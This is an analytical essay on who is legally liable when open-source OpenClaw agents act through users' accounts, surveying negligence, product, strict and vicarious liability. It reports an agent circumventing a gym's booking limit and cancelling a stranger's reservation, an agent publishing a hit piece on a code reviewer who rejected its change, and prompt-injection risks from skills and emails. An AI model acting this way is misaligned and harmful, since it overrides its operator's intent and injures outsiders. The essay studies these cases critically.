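# Who is responsible for open-source AI agents that people run with access to their own accounts

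## What personal agents are, how they reach accounts, and who is involved

A personal AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and carries out multi-step tasks for one person, using that person's accounts, files and devices. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only returns text, an agent sends the email, moves the calendar entry or fills in the booking form itself. The best-known example is OpenClaw, free and open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. OpenClaw is agent software, the program that connects a model to tools, memory and accounts. The model usually comes from a separate company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

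The person who installs and runs an agent, the operator, combines a program written largely by volunteers, a model rented from a company, add-ons from strangers, and logins to services whose providers may not know the agent exists. This combination sometimes harms the operator. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* mentions an AI assistant that kept deleting a Meta executive's email inbox despite repeated orders to stop. It can also harm people who never chose to use an agent. After a programmer rejected an OpenClaw agent's code, the agent wrote a hostile article about the programmer. The law has not settled who should pay for either kind of harm.

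### From a chat message to an action

The central program in an OpenClaw installation is the Gateway, which runs continuously on a computer the operator controls, such as a laptop, a spare desktop or a rented server. According to *The trust boundary*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the Gateway maintains the connections to chat apps such as Telegram, Signal and Discord, and holds the settings and stored credentials. The operator gives the agent work by messaging it in one of those apps.

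OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides what happens next into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. In plainer terms:

1. The Gateway receives the message and matches it to a conversation.
2. It assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: the message, the earlier conversation, standing instructions, notes from memory, and descriptions of the available tools.
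3. It sends that bundle to the model, usually over the internet to the model supplier's servers.
4. The model returns either a reply for the operator or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command, open a web page or send some data to a website.
5. The software on the operator's machine carries out the request, with the operator's credentials where it needs them, and sends the result back to the model.
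6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model produces a final reply, which the Gateway delivers and saves.

The model runs on a company's servers and chooses the action, and the operator's computer performs it. A shop or email provider then receives a request with valid credentials from that computer, and often can't easily tell it from one the operator made by hand.

Some services issue those credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act in a user's account without the password. The program gets a token that permits a named set of actions, called scopes. For other services, the agent may use a saved password, an access key, or a browser in which the operator is already logged in. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, says such an agent can open web pages, fill in forms, read documents and send messages on the operator's behalf.

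The agent's memory is a set of plain text files. The model retains nothing between sessions except what the software saves to disk, so OpenClaw loads a file of the operator's preferences and a file of long-term facts at the start of each session, and adds daily notes. An operator can write a limit into these files, such as "never email a client without asking me", and the model will read it every time. But according to the project's memory guide, memory "does not enforce policy", so an operator who wants a hard limit has to set it in the approval or sandbox settings.

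A skill is a folder of instructions, often with code, that teaches the agent a task. Operators can write their own skills or download other people's from ClawHub, the project's public registry. The instructions go into the model's context, so a skill's author, who may be malicious, gains some influence over what the agent does with the operator's accounts. Anyone whose email or web page the agent reads also gains some influence, though it is less direct. Text in an email or web page that the agent treats as an instruction is called a prompt injection.

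The agent also runs when nobody has asked it anything. Older versions had a "heartbeat", which by default woke the model every 30 minutes to "surface anything that needs attention", as OpenClaw puts it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that setup now creates a scheduled job called "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes unless the provider supplies another interval. The operator can edit or delete this job. Krebs on Security (2026), the news site of security journalist Brian Krebs, says that running unprompted is what separates OpenClaw from a passive assistant that waits for commands. It also makes blame harder to assign, since the agent may act without a particular human request.

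### What the agent can reach by default

A newly installed OpenClaw agent can do roughly what the operator's own user account can do on the machine. It starts in a folder called the workspace, but OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* warns that this folder is "not a hard sandbox" (a closed environment that limits what a program can touch). A tool that receives a full file path can reach tax returns, photographs or saved keys elsewhere on the disk. OpenClaw ships with sandboxing off, and the agent runs commands without asking the operator for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls the lack of approval prompts an intentional default. It also says that an agent can run arbitrary commands, read and write files, use network services, and message anyone on the channels the operator has connected.

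An operator can make these settings stricter. The standard sandbox blocks network access and changes to its own system files, the operator can require approval before commands run, and two built-in commands print the current settings and flag risky ones. But the operator has to know these options exist and accept their drawbacks. As Krebs on Security observed, OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, so each restriction makes it less worth installing.

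The maintainers, who write, review and release the software, designed it for one trusted operator or a small team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority. In the maintainers' experience, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They advise operators to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage it could do. They close a security report without action if it shows only a successful prompt injection and no bypass of a login, a policy setting or a sandbox.

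This is a reasonable way for engineers to sort bug reports, since the maintainers do not make the models. It also makes the operator responsible for most of what happens inside their own installation, but it was written by an interested party, and no court has to accept it. The threat model covers people who might attack the operator through the agent, but not strangers whom the agent harms while doing what the operator asked.

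### From hobby project to foundation

Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* describes it as a weekend project in which security was not the main concern. Steinberger has acknowledged this and promised to make security the main priority from then on. By January 2026 the project was called Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, but he disliked that name and changed it to OpenClaw three days later.

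Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that the project had more than 116,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks, which are copies that other people make to modify. Stars measure interest but are a poor guide to how many people run the software. The Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw. One maintainer, known as Shadow, warned on the project's chat server that it was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, made the software easier for such people to install.

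On 14 February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. Many volunteer projects have no such organisation behind them. Steinberger, the project's original author, now works for a company that supplies models.

OpenClaw is released under the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software as long as they keep the licence notice. The licence offers the software "as is", with no warranty and no liability for its authors. Both terms matter for blame. Because anyone may change the software, people run altered versions that the maintainers have never seen. The disclaimer is directed at people who take the software, and a stranger harmed by an agent has not agreed to it.

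### The Melbourne gym case

On 10 August 2026, ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that a man it identified only as Andrew had asked an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. Cyber Daily, an Australian security news site, credits the report to the ABC's Cam Wilson. The OECD incident record *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) places the gym in Melbourne, though its summary is AI-generated.

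Andrew first asked the agent to book his morning gym classes, which he found a chore. Minutes later it told him it had found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym permitted (weeks ahead in some versions of the story, months in others). Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, so he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's reply, as reported by the ABC. The agent said the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this on the person in first place, and the cancellation "actually went through", which moved Andrew up to third.

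The agent was using the booking system's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, and the API had an elementary flaw. It should check who is sending each request and whether that person is allowed to make that change to that particular record. The second check was missing for cancellations, so one member could cancel another's place. PhoneArena, a technology news site, reports that the commands for making a reservation and joining a waiting list did have the check. This is why the agent couldn't reverse the cancellation when Andrew, alarmed, told it to. Putting the stranger back on the list meant making a booking in somebody else's name, which the system correctly blocked.

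The agent's reply included an apology for not doing a dry run. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* pointed out that the apology covered the method but not the act itself. Andrew later had the agent write to the booking software's supplier about the flaw, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

How much of this Andrew should have foreseen depends on the request. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says the episode began with an "innocuous request", and Engadget wondered whether he was supposed to add that the agent should not hack anything or remove anyone. That seems right for the first request. The second is harder to defend, because by then Andrew had a message on his screen reporting that the agent had got around the gym's limit, and moving up a queue means getting ahead of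 the people in it. Still, asking whether something is possible is very different from ordering a stranger's removal.

The story calls for some caution because it rests on Andrew's account and on images of the chat that the ABC published. Engadget reported that neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and Information Age found many readers who doubted him for that reason. Online commentators dated the episode to April and noted that an earlier blog post about it had disappeared.

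Still, the behaviour itself is credible. The security company Aikido recreated the situation on an invented booking site with the same two weaknesses. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026), an aggregator's summary of that work, reports that an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got around the booking limit in nine of ten runs and cancelled another member's confirmed booking in two. Ten runs on a site built to be vulnerable are little evidence of how often this happens in practice, but they make it hard to dismiss Andrew's story as impossible.

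Steinberger told Information Age that the same thing could happen with "any harness" (the software around a model), and that the latest models from the leading companies would usually refuse. He also said that nobody had specified the exact model, but the programmer and blogger Simon Willison attributes the agent's message to Opus 4.6, the model that Aikido tested (Willison, 2026). If Steinberger and Willison are both right, the fault lies partly in an older model's judgment, and a newer model might have left the waiting list alone.

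The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice the next day. ASD (2026) classed the removal as specification gaming, in which a system achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to have a person review and approve their actions, especially when those actions might affect other users. It advised organisations with online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities, authenticate users properly, and expect agents to find flaws quickly. The notice gives no separate advice to people who write agent software or to companies that supply models.

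### Who controls what

"Software is not a legal person," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC, and only a legal person can be liable. A claim over the gym booking would therefore have to be made against a human or an organisation. The Next Web listed four candidates for responsibility: the user, OpenClaw's developers, the company behind the model, and the gym. Cases of this kind involve other parties as well.

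| Party | What it controls | In the gym case |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which accounts the agent can use, the approval and sandbox settings, the choice of model and skills, the instructions | Andrew |
| Maintainers | The code, the default settings, the warnings, the security fixes | Steinberger, other contributors and the OpenClaw Foundation |
| Skill authors | The instructions and code inside an add-on | No reported role |
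| Registry | Which skills it lists, how it checks them, when it removes them | No reported role |
| Model supplier | How the model behaves, what it refuses, the terms of use, whether a customer keeps access | Anthropic |
| Commercial host | The server and its preset configuration, sometimes the model access as well | No reported role |
| Account service | What a login permits, the checks on each request, the logs, whether an action is reversible | The gym and the supplier of its booking software |
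| Third party | Nothing | The member who lost a place |

One party can fill several of these roles, and several parties can share one. A company that rents out ready-made OpenClaw agents may choose the settings that an individual operator would otherwise choose, and an operator who edits the code takes over part of the maintainers' job. In the gym case, the role of account service was split between the business that wrote the faulty interface and the business that chose the product and relied on it.

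The parties differ as much in what they can see as in what they can do. The model supplier's servers process every step of a run, including the one in which the model proposes to cancel a stranger's booking. The maintainers see none of it, and because anyone can copy free software, they don't even know who their users are. An operator can in principle see everything, but without approval prompts, in practice reads about the agent's actions afterwards, as Andrew did.

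Several of them could have prevented the cancellation. Andrew could have required approval for each command, though he might well not have understood a prompt showing a line of API code. OpenClaw could have shipped with approvals on. Anthropic's model could have declined. The supplier of the booking software could have added the missing check, which is the only one of the four fixes that would have worked every time, against human members as well as agents. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, made a similar point to Information Age, saying that the AI found an existing vulnerability faster than a human would. But the booking supplier's carelessness does not by itself clear the others of responsibility.

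### Four kinds of liability

Lawyers have four main ways to hold someone responsible for harm like this, though the details vary between countries. The gym case would be a weak lawsuit under any of them, because a court is unlikely to compensate someone for losing a place on a waiting list. The stakes are clearer if the same cancellation happens on a waiting list for surgery.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The member who lost the place would have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, breached that duty, and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises. The member could argue that Andrew was negligent because he let an agent act freely and then asked it to move him up a queue after learning that it had already evaded the gym's limit. They could also argue that the supplier of the booking software was negligent because of the missing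 check. More than one defendant can be negligent over the same event.

Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove that the defendant's activity or thing caused the harm, and having been careful is no defence. Many legal systems apply this kind of rule to people who keep dangerous wild animals. If a legislature applied it to operators of agents, Andrew would be liable for the cancellation even if he had read all the documentation and chosen every setting sensibly.

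Product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for harm that a defect in its product causes. It is often strict, meaning the injured person must prove the defect but not that the manufacturer was careless. The gym member would most naturally claim that the defect was OpenClaw's default of running commands without approval, or a model that treats a live cancellation as a harmless test. A court would first have to decide whether software that volunteers give away is legally a product, and whether the people who wrote it count as manufacturers.

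Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong that another commits on their behalf, as an employer does for an employee. If Andrew had employed a human assistant to sort out his bookings, and the assistant had deleted a stranger's place, the stranger could have claimed against Andrew as the employer. The doctrine doesn't directly cover OpenClaw, even though lawyers use the word "agent" for a person with authority to act for someone else. As Delaney's point implies, it requires a wrong by another legal person, and OpenClaw is not one. A court would have to either extend the doctrine by analogy or treat the agent as a tool and ask what Andrew himself did wrong.

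## The view that the person running the agent should answer for it

The simplest answer is that the operator should pay for the harm. The operator chooses to run a personal agent, picks the software and the model, writes the instructions, hands over the logins, and can switch the agent off. The operator also gets whatever the agent produces, whether that is a gym class or a tidier inbox. A stranger whom the agent harms did none of this and gained nothing from it, so if one of the two has to bear the loss, it is hard to see why it should be the stranger.

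This view fits the way the law already treats property. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which don't. AI systems are objects wherever the law has settled the question. When an object causes harm, courts normally look for a responsible person, such as the manufacturer of a product or the owner of an animal. While debating an AI bill, the California Legislature (2025) summarised the state's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care "in the management of their property or person". A program running on the operator's own computer looks a lot like property that the operator manages.

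Supporters of this view also argue on practical grounds that only the operator knows what the agent is for and whom it might affect. Holding operators responsible gives them a reason to turn on approvals, withhold a login, or decide that the agent isn't worth running.

It is less clear how far the operator's responsibility should extend. Courts can already hold careless operators liable under ordinary rules, but holding careful operators liable too would in most places require a new law, or at least a judge willing to stretch existing law.

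### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change meant to speed up matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, as Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and it had reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself and spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to accept from anyone.

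The agent then researched Shambaugh and published an article of about 1,100 words on its blog, attacking him by name. It later posted an apology, but the article stayed up. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online supported the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, and had its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data. These precautions did not protect anyone the agent might write about. The operator also switched between models from several suppliers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

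The operator supervised the agent little, describing the relationship as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". The operator told the agent to find and fix bugs, schedule its own checks of GitHub, and blog often, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction to its article, the operator told it to "act more professional" and, by their own account, said nothing else. The agent kept running for six more days, and the operator has not explained why.

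The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. (One sentence of the denial actually reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.)

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a file called SOUL.md, and the operator published this agent's copy. It described the agent as "a scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech, and not "stand down" when it was right. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the agent was told not to be an asshole or leak private material, and that "everything else is fair game". The file contained no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary it was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its safety training. Like OpenClaw's default version, the file also included an invitation for the agent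 to rewrite it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the article on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He cited three signs that the agent acted alone: it was active for 59 hours without a break, its long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched them, and its prose was quite unlike the operator's misspelt statement. However, nobody can verify the operator's account, and the published file could be made up. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within a couple of hours of the story going viral, though Shambaugh suspects they were unrelated opportunists.

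These odds are the judgment of one man, who was the target of the attack, but they make little difference to who is responsible. If a human ordered or wrote the attack, that human is its author in the ordinary sense. If the agent acted alone, it did so on a blog that the operator had told it to keep, and nobody was checking the posts. The person behind the account is the obvious one to hold responsible in both cases, though how badly they behaved depends on which is true.

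### Negligence and defamation on those facts

In a negligence claim, Shambaugh would have little trouble showing that the operator was careless. The operator gave a program a combative personality and a public platform, told it not to ask before replying to people, and left it running after learning that something had gone wrong. Causation would also be reasonably easy to show, since requiring human review of each post before publication would have given the operator the chance to stop this one.

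The weak point of a negligence claim is the loss. Shambaugh describes harm to his reputation, not physical or financial harm, and common-law courts are reluctant to let people sue in negligence for reputational damage alone. They generally leave such claims to defamation law, which has its own tests and defences.

Defamation is publishing to other people a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Shambaugh says that the article contained "obvious factual hallucinations", and his claim would have to rest on those errors, because American law protects opinion, even when it is insulting, and much of any rant is opinion. He would also have to show that the operator, who says they never read the article, published it. That seems achievable, because the operator arranged for the blog to exist, told the agent to post to it frequently, and chose not to look first. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*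 (Krook, 2026), a study mainly of English criminal law, argues similarly that a user who tells an agent to send an email might be responsible if the text is defamatory, because it is foreseeable that the agent will write the text and send it.

American law also requires the person suing to show that the publisher was at fault in getting the facts wrong. A private individual usually has to show only negligence, and an operator who checked nothing has little defense against that. A public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If a court decided that a maintainer of well-known software was a public figure for this purpose, Shambaugh's claim would be much harder to prove, because American courts do not treat failing to check, by itself, as recklessness.

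The operator's position gets worse after publication, because by then they knew about the article and the objections to it, and could have taken it down. American common law can make someone liable for knowingly leaving defamatory material on property they control, but courts developed that rule for things like graffiti on a tavern wall and might not extend it to a blog. "I would have stopped it if I had looked" is a poor defence here, and a defamation claim looks like a better option than a negligence claim, provided that somebody can identify the operator.

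### California's bar on blaming the machine

In California, an operator can no longer defend a claim just by saying that nobody told the agent to do it. The state's AB 316, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* lists as effective from 1 January 2026, covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The word "used" covers private individuals as well as companies, and "modified" could cover an operator who edits the code. The law had been in force for about six weeks when the article about Shambaugh appeared, but it would matter only if California law governed the claim.

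*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a press release from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls the measure "a simple but powerful guardrail". It is simple, but the full text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) makes it look less powerful. The last subsection preserves every other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and lets a defendant present evidence that someone else was at fault. The law also creates no new duty or right to sue, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, defamation or some other wrong.

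An operator in California can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but can still argue that no reasonable person would have expected it to act as it did. Logs showing that the agent did something nobody had asked for will often be the evidence for both arguments. Judges will have to decide how much of the forbidden argument to allow when it is presented as an argument about foreseeability.

### Answering for the agent as for an employee

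Under vicarious liability, the injured person would not have to prove that the operator was careless. The obstacle is the legal definition of an agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the definition in the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American common law. The Restatement defines agency as a consensual relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another person (the agent) may act on the principal's behalf, under the principal's control, and with power to affect the principal's legal relations.

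OpenClaw is not a legal person and cannot consent to anything. It also cannot be taken to court, as a human agent who exceeds their authority can. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, conclude that an AI can be neither an "employee" nor an "agent" in the legal sense, and that the rule making employers liable for employees therefore does not apply.

Courts may be able to reach a similar result without that rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), discussing a government department in India, accepts that a model cannot consent to be anyone's agent. But the department configured the system, gave it credentials, and presented it to citizens as acting for the department, so a court would probably treat it as the department's instrument. Private operators also configure their agents and supply the credentials, but they vary a lot in whether they present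 the agent as acting for them. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, stayed hidden.

Roman law also offers a precedent, since it made masters answer for the business dealings of their slaves, who had no legal personality. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) recounts that creditors could sue the master over these dealings. He owed the full amount if he had ordered the transaction, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage.

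If a court did extend the employment rule to software, an operator would argue that the agent had acted outside its job, because employers answer only for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. An employer is still liable if a delivery driver crashes on a slightly longer route taken to buy lunch (a "detour"), but usually not if the driver takes the van away for the weekend (a "frolic"). Rathbun's operator could say that the job was fixing bugs. Shambaugh could answer that it also included replying to comments and blogging about the work, and that the article was both a reply and a blog post.

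### Yao's framework and its rivals

In June 2026, Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, set out a way for courts to decide which of these older rules to borrow. Yao adapts the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together, and asks how the harmful step related to the human's plan. The answer puts each step, rather than the whole incident, into one of these categories:

| Relationship | Rule that Yao borrows | Consequence |
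|---|---|---|
| The human controls each step and uses the AI as a tool | Ordinary law on defective products and warnings | The maker answers if the tool itself is defective |
| The human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | The rule for independent contractors | The operator is not automatically liable, but may share the fault after knowingly granting broad powers |
| The AI advises and the human acts | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The human shares the fault after ignoring clear warnings of uncertainty |
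| The agent drifts to an aim that nobody gave it | Frolic and detour | The operator's vicarious liability ends, and the developer is strictly liable for the design |

The contractor rule matters most for personal agents. Someone who hires a builder and lets the builder decide how to do the work is generally not liable for the builder's carelessness, but an employer who controls how the work is done generally is liable. Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The sponsorship was not a frolic, because it was a means to the goal he had set. But he hadn't chosen or approved it, and Yao would look first at whether the software should have stopped to ask.

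A court would sort the cases by reading the agent's log and asking whether a human had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harm, and whether the harmful step was within the permissions granted. It would also ask whether the agent had taken a high-risk action, such as one that was irreversible or affected outsiders, without getting confirmation.

The Rathbun case falls into more than one category. The operator set lawful goals and left the means to the agent. The agent then apparently drifted into a personal attack, which it published without review. Yao argues that the operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer may bear the main responsibility if the system allowed the agent to publish without a review step.

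Much of this is an argument against making the operator pay, and I find it only partly convincing for self-run agents. Read literally, the contractor rule rewards neglect, since an operator who tells the agent "dont ask me" exercises less control than one who checks its work. Yao tries to prevent this by counting it against users if they knowingly gave the agent autonomy. A deeper problem is that excusing the operator may leave the victim with only unpaid volunteers and a distant model supplier to pursue, whereas the victim of a careless builder can sue the builder.

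Yao also writes mostly as though a company had built and configured the whole system. With OpenClaw, the operator does much of what Yao expects of a deployer, including choosing the permissions and keeping the logs. When logs are missing, Yao would let courts draw adverse inferences against whoever controlled the logging. Shambaugh notes that there are no activity logs for the Rathbun agent beyond what it did on GitHub, so that rule might well work against the operator. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

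Mukherjee and Chang think this kind of sorting cannot work. They argue that the human and the system shape each other's behaviour so continuously that nobody can say who contributed what, and that logs record inputs and outputs without showing where an idea came from. Instead of tracing the cause, they would put strict or no-fault liability on the developers and organisations with the most control over the risk in advance. They also worry about what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Their example is a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with the car's Autopilot engaged.

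That is a serious worry about operators who install an agent, accept the defaults and don't know what it can do. It fits Rathbun's operator less well, because Tesla sold the driver a finished product, while this operator ran an experiment on other people's projects and told the program not to check in. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang propose a less drastic approach, in which a judge would examine how the system pursues goals, predicts outcomes and limits its own actions, as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care. The judge would then trace those features back to the humans who shaped them. But they warn that a general and lawful instruction may be too remote from the eventual wrong to make the user liable.

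Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of things that can go wrong with a representative, but would not extend it to software. They look to engineering for solutions, especially the APIs through which an agent has to make its requests. A well-built API stops an agent more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit. But somebody still has to answer when an API is not well built, as at the Melbourne gym.

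### The comparison with animals

Like an AI agent, a dog is property that acts on its own, and courts have long decided when its owner must pay for the harm it does. Comparing an agent to a dog avoids the problem with comparing it to an employee, because a dog's owner can be liable without anyone pretending that the dog is a legal person or that it agreed to anything.

England's Animals Act 1971 imposes strict liability on the keeper of a dangerous species, but for an ordinary animal such as a dog, liability usually depends on the keeper knowing about a dangerous trait. American law likewise imposes strict liability on the keeper of a domestic animal that they know, or have reason to know, is abnormally dangerous.

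Krook suggests a new law for AI agents modelled on the 1971 Act, with the user as keeper. The law would need a test for which agents count as dangerous, and Krook suggests criteria such as known criminal tendencies or a lack of safeguards. An OpenClaw agent that can run any command without approval might qualify. But Krook accepts that foreseeability would probably still be an issue, because it would matter what the keeper knew. If agents misbehave rarely and at random, a keeper whose agent has never misbehaved before can say they had no warning.

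An online forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further, proposing that anyone who deploys an AI should answer for its acts as if they had done them personally, in criminal as well as civil law. It explicitly includes a private individual running a DeepSeek model at home. One commenter replied that an owner should pay for the stitches when a dog bites someone, but that treating the owner as having bitten the victim would be "frankly deranged". Another pointed out that an AI is a machine, and that the law doesn't impose strict liability for every machine malfunction. Neither comment is legal authority, but the distinction between paying for damage and being guilty of a crime is sound.

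Another objection to strict liability comes from *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026), which argues that making an operator pay deters nothing if the operator could not practicably have prevented the harm. That is right about precautions, since the operator had no practicable one to take. But a person who expects to pay for an agent's accidents may decide not to run it, or to run it only on tasks where accidents would cost little. Strict liability also compensates the injured person, who needs the money whether or not it deters anyone.

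### The gym case and the trouble with criminal law

The negligence argument against Andrew, the Melbourne gym member, rests on his second request. The employment comparison also works against him, because the cancellation was a way of doing the task he had set and therefore not a frolic. But under Yao's approach, Andrew would not be automatically liable, because he set the goal and the agent chose the means. The central question would be why the software could affect an outsider without asking Andrew first. Under the rules for dogs, the agent's earlier message about getting around the booking limit might count as notice to Andrew that the agent could cause harm.

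Criminal law is a much worse fit because the relevant offences depend on what a person intended and knew. If a human member had deliberately exploited the same flaw to cancel a rival's booking, prosecutors could at least consider a charge of unauthorised access or modification. Australia's basic federal offence requires that the person intended to cause the access or modification and knew it was unauthorised. Britain's Computer Misuse Act sets a similar test for its basic offence. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation.

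Andrew asked whether the agent could move him up a waiting list. By his account, he learned about the cancellation afterwards and tried to reverse it, so he neither intended it nor knew about it when it happened. The agent made the change, but in law it cannot have a guilty mind, so no one person both committed the act and had the intent that the offence requires.

Criminal law can hold people responsible for crimes they commit through others. Krook gives the old English case of Saunders, who handed his wife a poisoned apple, which she innocently passed to their child. The court convicted Saunders of murder, although his wife had done the fatal act. The same reasoning would apply to an operator who deliberately used an agent to break into a system, but not to one who gave the agent instructions with no criminal purpose. Krook worked through five scenarios with four possible culprits in each,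 and found that only one of the 20 combinations made someone clearly liable, the one in which the user meant to commit the crime.

There are some ways around this, but none is very satisfying here. Courts can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and an operator who says "dont ask me" may appear deliberately ignorant. But the operator usually has to have suspected that a crime was under way, not just been uninterested. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay, whose work the law firm Jones Walker has summarised, argue that autonomy is less of a puzzle if we understand legal intent "functionally rather than metaphysically". Courts routinely infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. But a company normally has a human employee whose intent the court can attribute to it. There was no such human in the gym case, and convicting Andrew based on the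 program's apparent intent would punish him for a state of mind he never had.

### Whether the operator could have known

The main objection to blaming operators is that they could not have foreseen the harm, and negligence law does not hold people liable for harm they could not foresee. Rathbun's operator expected the agent to fix bugs, but it wrote a personal attack. An agent might follow the same instructions for months without trouble, and the operator can't check in advance every action the model might take. How well people can predict and stop their agents in practice is a separate question that depends on factual evidence.

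Defenders of this view reply that courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Someone who leaves a toddler alone in a kitchen can be at fault without predicting which pan the child will pull down. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that AI has not displaced ordinary doctrines such as foreseeability. Yao summarises the point this way: AI failures are foreseeable as a class even when particular ones are not. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also rejects the idea that unpredictability defeats liability, and compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts have long dealt with patients who might have recovered or died whatever the doctor did.

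The strength of this reply depends on the date. When MJ Rathbun published its article, OpenClaw was less than three months old, and Shambaugh called the incident the first of its kind. An operator could say with some justification that nobody had heard of an agent retaliating against a reviewer, but they would have a harder time explaining the six days after they found out.

Later operators have less excuse. The Rathbun and gym stories received wide coverage, and OpenClaw's documentation tells operators to assume that the model can be manipulated. Since August 2026, Australia's signals agency has advised people to review an agent's actions when those actions might affect others. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents case studies of agent failures but notes that courts have no established doctrine for them. Krook expects the standard to tighten as the risks become common knowledge and an ordinary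 person can no longer claim to be surprised.

But this reply also counts against the other parties. If any reasonable operator now knows that agents sometimes harm outsiders, so do the maintainers who ship the software with approvals switched off and the companies whose models choose the actions. Yao accepts that general foreseeability can help show that someone owed a duty of care. But a court cannot use it to decide how to divide the fault among several parties who all had reason to expect trouble.

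## The view that the software's authors should answer as makers of a product

OpenClaw's developers knew about its dangers before most operators did. They warn in their documentation that outsiders can manipulate the model and that the workspace folder does not confine the agent, and they describe the lack of approval prompts as a deliberate choice. If a manufacturer published similar warnings about a table saw and then shipped it with the blade guard off, an injured carpenter would have a good chance of winning a lawsuit. Supporters of this view would treat agent software the same way and make its developers pay damages when an unsafe design hurts someone.

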